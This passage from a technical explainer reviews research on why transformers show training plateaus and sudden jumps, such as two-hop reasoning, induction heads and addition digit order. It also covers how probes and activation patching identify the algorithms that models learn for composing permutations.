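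Some of these signs appear in language models too. In four models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between positions rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many of their outputs at that stage were one token repeated. This check did not test whether the models had partial solutions to particular tasks.

### From guessing to two lookups

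Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, worked out what a model was computing during and after a plateau. Their task resembles being told that Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Cara's mother, then being asked to name Ann's grandchild. Each input mixes five such chains, written in arbitrary symbols, and ends with the first symbol of one chain. The model has to give the last symbol of that chain.

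Over roughly its first 400 training steps, a three-layer transformer learned to answer with the end of a randomly chosen chain. With five chains, this strategy is right 20% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing among all 30 symbols. In path-finding puzzles, guessing among $k$ branches gives a similar plateau at $1/k$. Accuracy jumped around step 800 and soon approached 100%.

At step 400, the model identified the end of a chain without following it. It added weight to every name that appeared as a child and subtracted weight from every name that appeared as a parent. Beth appeared once as each, so her two contributions cancelled. Cara appeared only as a child, so her contribution remained. The model did not use the name in the question to choose between the chains.

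After the jump, the model used a stepwise strategy. Its first layer stored each parent's name alongside the child's. The second layer used Ann to find Beth, and the third used Beth to find Cara.

The model could also have learned an exact shortcut, in which it links each grandchild to its grandparent before using the question, then looks for the grandchild linked to Ann. On longer chains, this method needs far fewer layers than following one link at a time. With two hops, both methods fit in three layers and reach 100% accuracy, so final accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Guo and colleagues could tell which one the model had learned only by examining its attention.

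They also compared the small model with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model. When they added a second, irrelevant chain to the prompt, the probability Llama 2 gave to the right answer fell by about half, as if it were guessing between the two ends. After further training on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain, it did well on prompts with up to five chains in total. This suggests it had learned to follow the relevant chain, but the evidence is less direct than the attention patterns in the small model. Two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones when the prompt had several irrelevant chains.

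### When two plateaus merge

A plateau can also disappear from the curve because two methods have nearly the same accuracy. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where this can be calculated. In it, three codebooks each assign a label to each of 64 kinds of item. The model sees four items with their labels, all from one codebook, and then has to label a new item. To do so reliably, it must work out which codebook is in use.

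A small transformer with one attention head per layer passed through three stages, each with its own circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation).

| What the circuit uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the new item | 30–40% |
| The new item and the example labels, but not which item each label belongs to | About 75% |
| The new item and the example items paired with their labels | 100% |

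Attention patterns changed at the same times as accuracy. Accuracy was at the 30–40% level because the model had learned the item's label in each codebook but not which codebook applied.

It is less obvious how the example labels can help without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain this using a simpler version with two codebooks and $K$ kinds of item, in which no two items share a label within a codebook. The new item has two candidate labels. If one of them already appears among the four examples, it belongs to a different item, so the other candidate must be right. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise the model guesses between the two, which gives

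$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}.$$

That is 79% with 8 kinds of item, 56% with 32, and 52% with 128, which is barely better than the 50% available from the new item alone. Models restricted to this circuit closely matched the formula for 8, 16 and 32 kinds of item.

In the three-codebook task, the middle plateau disappeared when there were 128 or 256 kinds of item. Minegishi and colleagues describe the model as skipping a phase, but under their formula, the phase would be invisible even if the circuit did form. The accuracy curve alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model skipped the phase.

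Accuracy also may not reveal a transition when a model has more attention heads. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly even though attention measurements still changed abruptly. One head came to rely on the new item alone, and the other learned a circuit that used the paired examples.

Loss can sometimes distinguish methods with similar accuracy. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the eight stones in every Alchemy question has an accuracy of 12.5% and a loss of $\ln 8$, about 2.08. A model that is certain of the right answer to one question in eight and spreads its probability evenly over all 108 stones on the rest has almost the same accuracy, about 13%, but a loss of about 4.10.

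### Jumps that averages hide

Most accuracy curves average over several outputs, many questions and often several training runs. If accuracy jumps at different times for different outputs, questions or runs, the average can look gradual.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer to produce 16 bits, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The total loss had long plateaus and sharp drops. Plotting the loss for each output bit separately revealed that a drop came from the model suddenly learning one bit's rule. Models with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, learned the bits in different orders and at different times. (In number sequences, accuracy by position is informative for a similar reason.)

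Separating the outputs isn't always enough to distinguish the skills a model is learning. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, then grouped output digits whose losses fell in similar ways. The groups largely matched the digit's position in the answer, but they did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that did not; only 51% of the digits in the best group involved a carry. The researchers then split each change in loss according to the directions in which the model's weights had moved. In one of the resulting groups, 97% of the digits involved a carry, and some groups improved suddenly while the ordinary loss curve was flat.

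Skills may also develop at the same time. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) studies sorting, where the intended rule is to compare the lengths of two numbers first and their digits only if the lengths are equal. Transformers can learn these subskills in parallel, and the subskills can interfere with each other. The accuracy of such a model could still be factorised as in Alchemy, but the factors wouldn't have to rise one after another.

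Averaging over runs causes a similar problem. At each of five sizes, Baherwani and colleagues examined ten Pythia models that differed only in random seed. The models learned to continue a repeated sequence at points scattered across training, and some of the smaller ones never learned to do it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same kind of split when they compared models of different sizes. They trained hundreds of transformers on addition and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, some runs did well and others did poorly, with few in between. Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size because a growing share of runs succeeded, even though accuracy for a single seed could jump from one size to the next.

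In Alchemy, an average accuracy of 56% could mean that every run is partway to a solution, or that half are stuck at 12.5% and the other half have reached 100%. Plotting each run separately distinguishes these cases.

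## Why the easier part is learned first

Guo and colleagues' two-hop model learned to name the end of some chain before it learned to follow a chain. Models in the potion puzzle learned which stones were possible answers before they learned what the withheld potion did. A person working through either task by hand would do these things in the opposite order.

Researchers have proposed four explanations. The training signal for the intermediate step may be missing, the easier part may correlate more strongly with the input, training may have to cross flat regions of the loss one at a time, or networks may favour simple rules in general. These explanations overlap, but they have different implications for whether the easier part helps a model learn the harder part or delays it.

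### Choosing and naming

Suppose a model is given an image containing two handwritten digits and two pictures of garments, each one of ten kinds. If the digits match, the model must name the garment at the top right, and otherwise the one at the bottom left. The training data include the right name but not which picture it belongs to.

This is the main task in Hoffmann and colleagues' study of sudden improvements, which they call Eureka-moments. They describe it as a product,

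$$p(y \mid x, z)\cdot p(z \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $z$ is the intermediate result (which picture to use) and $y$ is the name. The first factor is naming and the second is choosing. Only $y$ enters the loss, so the model gets no direct feedback on $z$.

| What the model can do | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 10% | 2.30 |
| Choose the picture, but not name garments | 10% | 2.30 |
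| Name garments, but not choose the picture | 55% | 0.62 |
| Both steps | 100% | 0 |

A model that can name garments but can't choose between the two pictures picks the right one half the time. When it picks the wrong one, its answer is still correct one time in ten because both pictures show the same kind of garment, so its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. Learning to choose the right picture doesn't improve a model's accuracy if it can't name the garment in it.

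The same holds for partial skills. Let $s$ be the probability that the model chooses the right picture and $n$ the probability that it correctly names whatever it looks at. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,n + (1-s)\cdot 0.1.$$

At the start, $s = 0.5$ and $n = 0.1$. Raising $n$ by 0.1 adds five percentage points, while raising $s$ by 0.1 adds nothing, so naming improves first. Once $n$ is close to 1, raising $s$ by 0.1 adds nine points, more than raising $n$ ever did. This explains the order of learning, but not why there would be a long plateau in between.

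Not every network has one, either. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a ResNet, an image network without attention, on the same task with the same feedback missing. In all ten runs, it had learned both steps by the third epoch.

### Hundreds of epochs on a plateau

The transformers were much slower. Hoffmann and colleagues trained small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, for 300 epochs. They counted a run as having jumped when its accuracy on held-out images passed 70%, a level that requires both steps. Seven of ten runs jumped, at epoch 207 on average. When they extended training to 3,000 epochs, every run jumped, so the stuck models had only needed more training.

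The plateau reflected guessing about $z$. When the researchers made the top-right picture the correct one 65% of the time, models first learned to always use that picture, and the plateau rose accordingly. A similar plateau appeared without images. Given four numbers from 0 to 10, a one-layer transformer had to output the third if exactly one of the first two was even, and the fourth otherwise. Picking the third or fourth at random is correct 6/11 of the time, by the same calculation as above. Three of five runs got past this level.

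How the model had to choose made a large difference:

| What decides the choice | Runs that jumped | Average epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the two digits match | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| The same, with digits and garments in varying positions | 0 of 4 | – |
| Whether the two digits have the same colour | 4 of 4 | 92 |
| Whether the two pictures are in the same column | 4 of 4 | 14 |
| Whether both digits are from the same group, 1–2 or 3–4 | 0 of 4 | – |

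Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the choosing step plays a major role. But in another of their tasks, the model compares two digits as before, then names either the garment or the colour of the top-right picture. All four runs jumped, at epoch 12 on average. The comparison is the same as in the first row, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap. Choosing between two properties of one picture may be easier for a transformer than choosing between two places to look.

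That would fit the results from probes, small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. Probes could identify the digits in every layer of the stuck models, but they could identify the right picture only in a model that had jumped. The stuck models had the information they needed but had not combined it, and their early layers attended little to the digits.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace this to softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. When the score of a position changes slightly, its weight $w$ changes at a rate of $w(1-w)$, which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.01. If a model barely attends to the digits, a small change in their scores barely affects its answer, so training gets little signal for adjusting those scores. In the standard transformer, gradients (which training uses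 to adjust the model's parameters) were about three to ten times smaller for the parameters that control which positions the model attends to than for those that control what information it passes on.

To test the explanation, the researchers changed the softmax temperature, which divides the attention scores. A low temperature concentrates attention on a few positions, and a high one spreads it out.

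| Change | Runs that jumped | Average epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 8) | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Temperature 40 | 3 of 10 | 175 |
| Temperature 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| "Heat treatment": temperature rises from 1/3 to 8 | 10 of 10 | 74 |
| NormSoftmax: adapts the temperature to the spread of the scores | 10 of 10 | 28 |
| Equal gradient sizes for the different attention weights | 10 of 10 | 119 |

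The averages include only runs that jumped, so the early average at temperature 40 comes from three lucky runs. NormSoftmax also worked with all 36 combinations of random seed and learning-rate schedule, while the standard model worked with four.

Flatter attention hurt and sharper attention helped, which is good evidence that softmax is a cause of the delay on this task, though it is unlikely to be the only one. When positions varied, NormSoftmax worked in three of four runs, but changing the temperature worked in only one of four. On the digit-group task, neither NormSoftmax nor a lower temperature produced any jumps. Outside these puzzles, NormSoftmax made a sudden improvement happen earlier when RoBERTa, a language model, was trained on Wikipedia text.

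### Why addition starts with the thousands

A similar pattern appears even when the model gets feedback on every part of the answer, so missing feedback can't be the whole explanation. In *Shattered Compositionality*, small transformers add four numbers between 0 and 999, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and the loss covers every digit of the total. The transformers learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. The method taught in schools goes in the opposite order, starting with the units, the only column that needs no carry from another.

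The order was the same when the models wrote the total backwards, starting with the units digit. It was also the same in models about ten times larger and in a pretrained language model with a billion parameters.

The paper's explanation relies on mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Let $a_1a_2a_3$ be the digits of one of the four numbers, $e_0e_1e_2e_3$ the digits of the total, and $c_{i-1}$ the carry from column $i$ into the column on its left. If the numbers are uniformly random, then for $i$ and $j$ from 1 to 3,

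$$I(a_1; e_0) > 0, \qquad I(a_i; e_j) = 0, \qquad I(a_i; e_i \mid c_{i-1}) > 0.$$

The first statement is that a number's leading digit helps predict the thousands digit of the total. If the number begins with 9, for example, the total is likely to be larger.

According to the second, no single input digit helps predict any other digit of the total. If one number ends in 9, the last digit of the total is still equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, because the other numbers are random. Knowing three of the four units digits doesn't help either, so a model has to combine all four before its predictions of that digit improve.

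The third statement is that single digits become informative once a model has some representation of the carry. Suppose the units column produces no carry, so its digits add up to 9 at most. If one of them is 9, the others must be 0, and the total ends in 9. The researchers propose that learning the thousands digit gives the model information about the carry from the next column, and so on down to the units.

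The loss dropped sharply when the model's predictions began to show the correlations in the data. This is weak evidence, because a model that predicts a digit well will reproduce that digit's correlations however it learned to predict it.

The researchers got stronger evidence by training on totals written backwards, with the thousands digit replaced by a random digit from 0 to 3. Error rates on the other three digits stayed at about 90%, the same as blind guessing. Because random targets make training noisier, the researchers also ran a control with correct totals in which the thousands digit didn't count towards the loss. Error rates on the other three digits remained near 90% for 800,000 steps.

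When the total is written backwards, the thousands digit comes last, so the model can't have used it to predict the other digits. The benefit must come from something the network learns by training on this digit.

Other runs fit the explanation less well. When the researchers randomised the tens digit, the model still learned the units. When they randomised the hundreds digit in totals written forwards, it learned the tens and units, but took about five times as long. If each digit could only be learned after the one on its left, the model should not have learned these digits in either run.

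Multiplication provides another check because the last digit of a product, unlike that of a sum, correlates with single input digits. For instance, any whole number times 5 ends in 0 or 5. Models trained to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned the digits at both ends of the answer first.

### Saddle points

Correlations in the data don't predict how long a plateau should last, so some researchers study the loss as a landscape. Each location is a setting of the model's weights, and its height is the loss at that setting. A saddle point is like a mountain pass. The ground is level at the pass, rises towards the peaks on either side and falls away along the path. Training moves downhill at a speed that depends on the slope, so it becomes very slow near a pass even though there is lower ground ahead.

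Saddle points arise naturally when two parts of a model are useful only together. Let $u$ be how strongly a model attends to the right place and $v$ how strongly it uses what it finds there, and let the loss be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - uv)^2.$$

At $u = v = 0$ the slope is zero in every direction, because changing either number alone leaves $uv$ at zero. If both start at a small value $\varepsilon$, they grow roughly exponentially and reach a useful size after about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ units of time, which is 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Halfway through, the loss has fallen by only about 2%. Most of the decrease comes near the end, so the loss curve looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop, even though $u$ and $v$ grow steadily throughout.

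Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied a task with several such stages. Each token depends on the previous twelve, in three groups of four that differ in influence. The one-layer transformer had three attention heads, enough to give each group its own from the start, but by step 60 all three attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each group had its own head.

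The model's predictions changed accordingly. They first resembled those of a model that could see only four tokens, then eight, then twelve.

For a simplified version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues proved that identical heads all settle on the most influential group, because they receive identical updates and so can't separate. Heads that start out slightly different stay close together for a while, and the smaller the difference, the longer they stay close. In experiments where the heads started exactly equal, the model never got past the first group. When all groups had the same influence, the model learned in two stages instead of three, first one group and then the other two together. With less training data, it completed fewer stages.

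These groups contribute to the answer independently, so no step depends on another. Other researchers have analysed the induction head, a circuit whose parts do depend on each other. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so after "San Marino ... San" it predicts "Marino". One layer records which token came before each position, and the next layer uses that record to find the match.

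Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, analysed a model that had to learn this and an easier rule, copying the token two places before the current one. The model learned the copying rule almost completely while its loss on the induction part had fallen by less than 1%. A plateau followed, whose length is proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\, L\, \log(1/\sigma)}{w^2}.$$

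Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the copying rule relative to the induction part, $L$ is the sequence length, $\sigma$ is the size of the starting weights and $w$ sets how strongly the correct solution favours matching tokens. The logarithm arises as it did in the example with $u$ and $v$, because matching tokens depends on a product of two small weights, while attending to a fixed position depends on one weight that can change quickly from the start. The factor $(1+\alpha)^2 L$ appears because the induction part makes up a small share of the initial loss, especially in long sequences.

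In this theory, learning the easy rule doesn't interfere with learning the hard one. Each rule has its own attention head and its own output, and the easy one is learned faster. A larger $\alpha$ lengthens the plateau only because the two weights in the target add up to one, which leaves less weight for the induction part. But this separation comes partly from the analysis itself, which assigns the heads their roles in advance and trains the two layers one after the other.

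### Simple rules that cause delays

When two rules predict the same token, learning the easier one can hinder learning the other. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where a model can use either an induction head or a memorised pair, such as "San" followed by "Francisco".

The researchers proved that, for a broad class of tasks and a simplified transformer, training that starts on a certain low-dimensional surface in the space of weights stays on it. For a model with two layers and one head per layer, the surface has 28 dimensions, but only four mattered in practice. Three are the parts of an induction head: looking at the previous token, finding the match and outputting what followed it. The fourth is the memorised pair, which is useful by itself and was learned first. When they restricted training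 to these four directions, it went much as before.

After the model has memorised the pairs, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by a factor of approximately

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v,$$

where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and $f_v$ is the share of common tokens whose partner in this text isn't the usual one. If both are 10%, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head gets less than a fifth of its original gradient. The remaining cases no longer contribute because the model already gets them right.

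If the memorised rule is always right, the factor is zero. An exact shortcut could likewise leave a model with almost no loss to drive it towards another method. Repetition instead strengthens the gradient for the induction head, making it about $b$ times as large if the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long text.

The theorem does not prove that ordinary training moves toward this surface when it starts elsewhere, though the trained models did get closer to it. The theorem also assumes that the value projections, the weights that control what each head passes on, stay fixed.

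Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported experimental signs of such a delay in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained transformers on sequences made up of two or three distinct symbols, in which each symbol's probability depends on the one before. Every sequence has its own probabilities, which the model has to estimate as it reads.

Suppose the next symbol is A 90% of the time after an A and 60% of the time after a B, so that about 86% of all symbols are A. A model that only counts symbols will predict A with 86% probability everywhere, which is close after A but far off after B. A model that counts pairs gets both right. The transformers began with equal probabilities for all symbols, then matched the single-symbol counts, stopped improving for a while, and finally switched to pair counts. When the task depended on the previous two symbols, they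 went through single symbols, pairs and triples in turn.

To test whether the single-symbol stage helped, Edelman and colleagues trained models on sequences in which counting single symbols was useless. For example, if A and B each follow the other 90% of the time, both make up half the sequence, and only pair counts are informative. These models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

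This suggests that the simpler solution delayed the better one, but it isn't conclusive, because the new sequences may also have provided clearer examples of how pairs work. Edelman and colleagues say only that the simple solution "may delay" the other. They contrast their result with a 2023 theory by Emmanuel Abbe and others, in which partial solutions speed up learning.

### What counts as simple?

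There is evidence that networks prefer simple rules, a tendency often called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on inputs with several features that each predict the answer perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest feature. Scrambling the complex features did not affect their performance, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

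The explanation is circular if "simple" just means "learned first", so it needs a separate definition of simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define the bias as a network's reliance on a low-dimensional projection of its input, meaning a few weighted sums of the input values. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes other approaches, including one based on how often randomly chosen weights produce a given function.

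Addition shows why the choice of definition matters. The units digit of the total is the simplest by the number of digits involved, since it depends on only four input digits, but the models learned it last. Morwani and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish it from the thousands digit, because each can be calculated from a single weighted sum. However, the thousands digit rises with the sum, while the units digit cycles through the same ten values. A definition that ranks steadily rising functions as simpler would predict the right order, but it would need support from other tasks.

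### Removing the easier part

In the first three explanations, a component useful only in combination with others gets little or no gradient until those others exist. Examples are choosing a picture before the model can name garments, a single units digit in a sum, and each part of an induction head.

None of the causes is sufficient alone. NormSoftmax moved the average jump from epoch 207 to epoch 28 without changing the data, so the length of a plateau doesn't depend only on correlations in the data. Edelman and colleagues also got rid of a long plateau by changing only the training data, so its length doesn't depend only on softmax either.

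The explanations differ most clearly over what should happen if the easier part is removed. Under the choose-and-name argument, a model that can't name garments should never learn to choose them. Wang, Yu and colleagues' theory implies that removing the copying rule should change nothing, as long as the induction part keeps the same weight. Under Musat and colleagues' theorem, removing memorised pairs should speed up learning of the induction head. In experiments, models failed to learn the lower digits without the thousands digit, but learned pair counting faster without the single-symbol signal.

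Some of this may depend on whether the finished method still uses the easier part. A model that solves the clothing task still has to name garments, but a model that counts pairs no longer needs single-symbol counts. In multi-step tasks, the final method may likewise keep a partial shortcut or drop it. Some of Li, Guo and Andreas's permutation models still used parity in their final method, while Guo and colleagues' two-hop model stopped picking chain ends at random. Addition is harder to place, because computing the units digit doesn't require the thousands digit.

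The evidence also comes from tasks with few dependent steps. Hoffmann and colleagues' tasks have two, and the theories of induction heads cover a single lookup. The same reasoning suggests that a model trained on a chain of ten steps, with feedback only on the last, might have to cross several plateaus. But these results don't show how the plateaus' lengths would add up, or whether the model would first learn a shortcut that removes the gradient.

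## Testing which method a trained model uses

A training curve can suggest that a model has stopped using a partial shortcut, but not which full solution it now uses. To find out, a researcher can work out what each method would store in each layer of the network, then look for it. Li and colleagues did this in the study where they found no permutation models that used a stepwise method. They compared four candidate algorithms using probes and activation patching, each of which can mislead when used alone.

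### Multiplying permutations

Li and colleagues write a rearrangement of five objects as five digits, which give the new position of each object in turn. For example, 42315 sends the first object to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, and leaves the others where they are, so it turns ABCDE into DBCAE. If 12534 comes next, it sends the object that is now third to position 5, the fourth to position 3 and the fifth to position 4, which gives DBAEC. The product of these two permutations is 32514, the single permutation that turns ABCDE directly into DBAEC.

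Every permutation also has a parity, odd or even, which depends on how many swaps it takes. 42315 takes one swap and 12534 takes two, so their product takes three and is odd. If $\epsilon$ is 0 for an even permutation and 1 for an odd one, then

$$\epsilon(a_1 a_2 \cdots a_t) = \epsilon(a_1) + \epsilon(a_2) + \cdots + \epsilon(a_t) \bmod 2.$$

A model can therefore find the parity of a product by counting the odd permutations, whatever order they come in.

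The models read 100 permutations and had to give the running product after each one. Li and colleagues generated a million such sequences, for three objects and for five, and trained on 90% of them. Most runs started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text.

### What a probe can show

To build a probe, a researcher freezes the model, collects its activations on many inputs and trains a small classifier to predict some quantity from them, such as the running product. If the probe predicts that quantity accurately on new inputs, the activations contain it in a form a simple classifier can extract.

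A flexible probe may do some of the work itself, however. The usual check is a control task, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains a second probe on those. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows why probes need controls. In all six language models it tested, control probes did as well as or better than probes for the colour of an object. The colour probes had the right colour among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time, but there were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by learning which ones were common.

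Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$ is

$$\left\lfloor N / B^D \right\rfloor \bmod B,$$

which suggests a stepwise method: compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder. The models answered 99.83% of test questions correctly. At the position where the model reads $D$, probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and $N/B^D$ nearly as well, with $R^2$ values of 1.00 and 0.96 (1 is a perfect prediction). A linear fit to the raw inputs managed only 0.25 and 0.50.

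Two further checks counted against the stepwise method, which the probes had made look likely. First, probes also recovered much of the same information from untrained networks with random weights. Second, Darade and Thorat replaced the activations that the answer positions received from the $D$ position with those from another input. The answer never changed when the other input had a different $N$ or $B$, but it switched to the other input's answer 99.84% of the time when $D$ was different. The answer positions therefore took only $D$ from that position, although the quotient was also readable there.

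### What activation patching can show

That second check was activation patching, the method that also exposed the shortcut in the 80-hop questions. Unlike a probe, it tests directly whether a model uses the information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying determines what is tested. Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the original activations were necessary.

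Restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results. Suppose component C works only if it gets correct input from both A and B. Restoring A alone doesn't fix the answer, because B is still wrong, so A looks irrelevant. But corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If C needs correct input from only one of them, restoring A fixes the answer, while corrupting A has no effect because B takes over. Some language models have backup attention heads that take over in the same way.

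Patching also detects only what differs between the two inputs. If both sequences of permutations have an odd product, patching between them cannot show where the model stores parity.

Patching may also put a network into a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across patching methods. In its constructed examples, a patch activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and the output still appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Researchers disagree about how often these dormant pathways matter in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

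For their main test, Li and colleagues changed only the first permutation in a sequence. They then ran the model on the changed sequence while restoring the original activations at the first $t$ positions of one layer, a method they call prefix patching. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the changed answer. The size of the effect is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{changed}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{changed}}}.$$

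A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the original answer, and 0 means it had no effect. The researchers varied $t$ and the layer to trace the influence of the first permutation through the network.

### Four algorithms and the traces they leave

Let $a_t$ be the permutation at position $t$, $s_t$ the running product up to position $t$, and $h_{t,l}$ what that position holds after layer $l$. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own permutation, so $h_{t,0} = a_t$.

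The sequential algorithm is the stepwise strategy. Each layer extends the running product by one position:

$$h_{t,l} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } l < t-1,\\ s_t & \text{if } l \ge t-1. \end{cases}$$

After layer 3, for example, the first four positions hold their running products and the others still hold single permutations.

The constant-depth parallel algorithm finishes every position within a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. For three objects, it could combine two counts, like those that solve the three-position dial.

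The associative algorithm is a form of pairing that gives every position its own running product. In layer $l$, each position combines what it holds with what the position $k = 2^{l-1}$ places earlier holds:

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-k,\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}.$$

After layer $l$, each position holds the product of the last $2^l$ permutations up to that position, or of all of them if there are fewer. For example, position 8 holds the product of permutations 7 and 8 after layer 1. In layer 2 it reads position 6, which covers 5 and 6, and in layer 3 it reads position 4, which covers 1 to 4, so it then holds the product of all eight.

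The parity-associative algorithm computes the answer in two parts. It first counts odd permutations, which gives the parity of every position within a few layers. It finds the rest of the answer by a procedure like pairing. For three objects, parity leaves three possible orders, and the second part determines which one is correct.

The two algorithms should produce different patching results. A patch restores the answer only if it covers the position where later layers read the effect of the first permutation. In the sequential algorithm, that position moves one place to the right with each layer. In the associative algorithm, its distance from the start doubles with each layer, at least when the sequence length is a power of two.

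| Algorithm | Prefix needed to restore the answer after layer $l$ | Running products a probe can read | Parities a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | First $l+1$ positions | First $l+1$ | At most the same ones |
| Constant-depth parallel | First position only, then the whole sequence from a fixed layer on | All, from a fixed layer on | All, from a fixed layer on |
| Associative | First $2^l$ positions | First $2^l$ | At most the same ones |
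| Parity-associative | First $2^l$ positions, but from an early layer on this leaves the parity wrong | First $2^l$ | All, from an early layer on |

The difference between the sequential and associative algorithms is clear on long sequences. In a sequence of 100 positions, both have finished two positions after layer 1, but by the end of layer 7 the sequential algorithm has finished only eight, while the associative one has finished all 100.

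### The two algorithms that appeared

Li and colleagues found that some models matched the associative pattern and the others matched the parity-associative one, both for three objects and for five. Probes and patching always gave the same classification. No model matched the constant-depth pattern, even for three objects, where a constant-depth algorithm exists.

None of the models matched the sequential pattern either. High accuracy on 100 permutations had already ruled it out as a complete method, since composing one permutation per layer would let a 12-layer model handle only 13 (the first needs no composing). The probes also showed that the sequence length a model could handle grew roughly exponentially with depth.

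*Ceiling of a Task* provides a similar check based on accuracy alone. On even rearrangements of five objects, models with two, four and eight layers tracked about the first 8, 30 and 110 moves. The sequential algorithm, which handles one step per layer, would allow only 3, 5 and 9. Doubling the number of moves with each layer would allow 4, 16 and 256. That doesn't fit well either, although the longest inputs had only 128 moves. Comparing models of different depths can therefore rule out the sequential algorithm, but it doesn't identify the shortcut.

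Several tests gave evidence for parity. In the three-object models, a probe for the running product gave the right order a probability of about one third around layer 2, as expected if only the parity is available there. When the two sequences in a patching test had different parities, patches in the middle layers restored the rest of the answer but left the parity wrong. Parity-associative models also had attention heads that favoured odd permutations. One three-object model had a head that did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while the highest figure in any associative model was 6%.

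During training, parity-associative models first learned the parity across all 100 positions and only then learned the full product, starting with short sequences and extending to long ones. Associative models improved on parity and the full product together, and they tended to converge faster and reach a lower loss.

Associative and parity-associative models were both nearly perfect up to a certain sequence length, usually close to the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Parity-associative models began to fail on the full product at a shorter length than on parity. Associative models began to fail on both at the same length, and generally handled longer sequences than parity-associative models did. Li and colleagues suspect that parity-associative models find the non-parity part by a brittle method that may involve memorisation.

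### Steering a model towards one or the other

Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models learned the associative and parity-associative algorithms about equally often. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

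A preliminary training task had a much stronger effect:

| Preliminary task | Effect on the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the product is odd or even | Models became parity-associative, including pretrained Pythia models that otherwise tended to become associative |
| Predict the next symbol in sequences where "topics" make some permutations more common | All models trained from random weights became associative |
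| Predict the next symbol in uniformly random sequences | No change |
| Compose the first 10, then 25, 50 and 100 permutations | No clear effect (two of five GPT-2 runs became associative) |

The random-sequence control shows that extra practice with the same symbols isn't enough; the task must also have some structure. The experiments don't establish why topics favour the associative algorithm.

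The difference also appeared early in the runs with increasing lengths. All five models handled 25 permutations perfectly, but when the length rose to 50, the associative models could extend their solution and the parity-associative models could not. Li and colleagues used differences in generalisation like this one to classify models after 10,000 training steps, long before the full patterns emerged.

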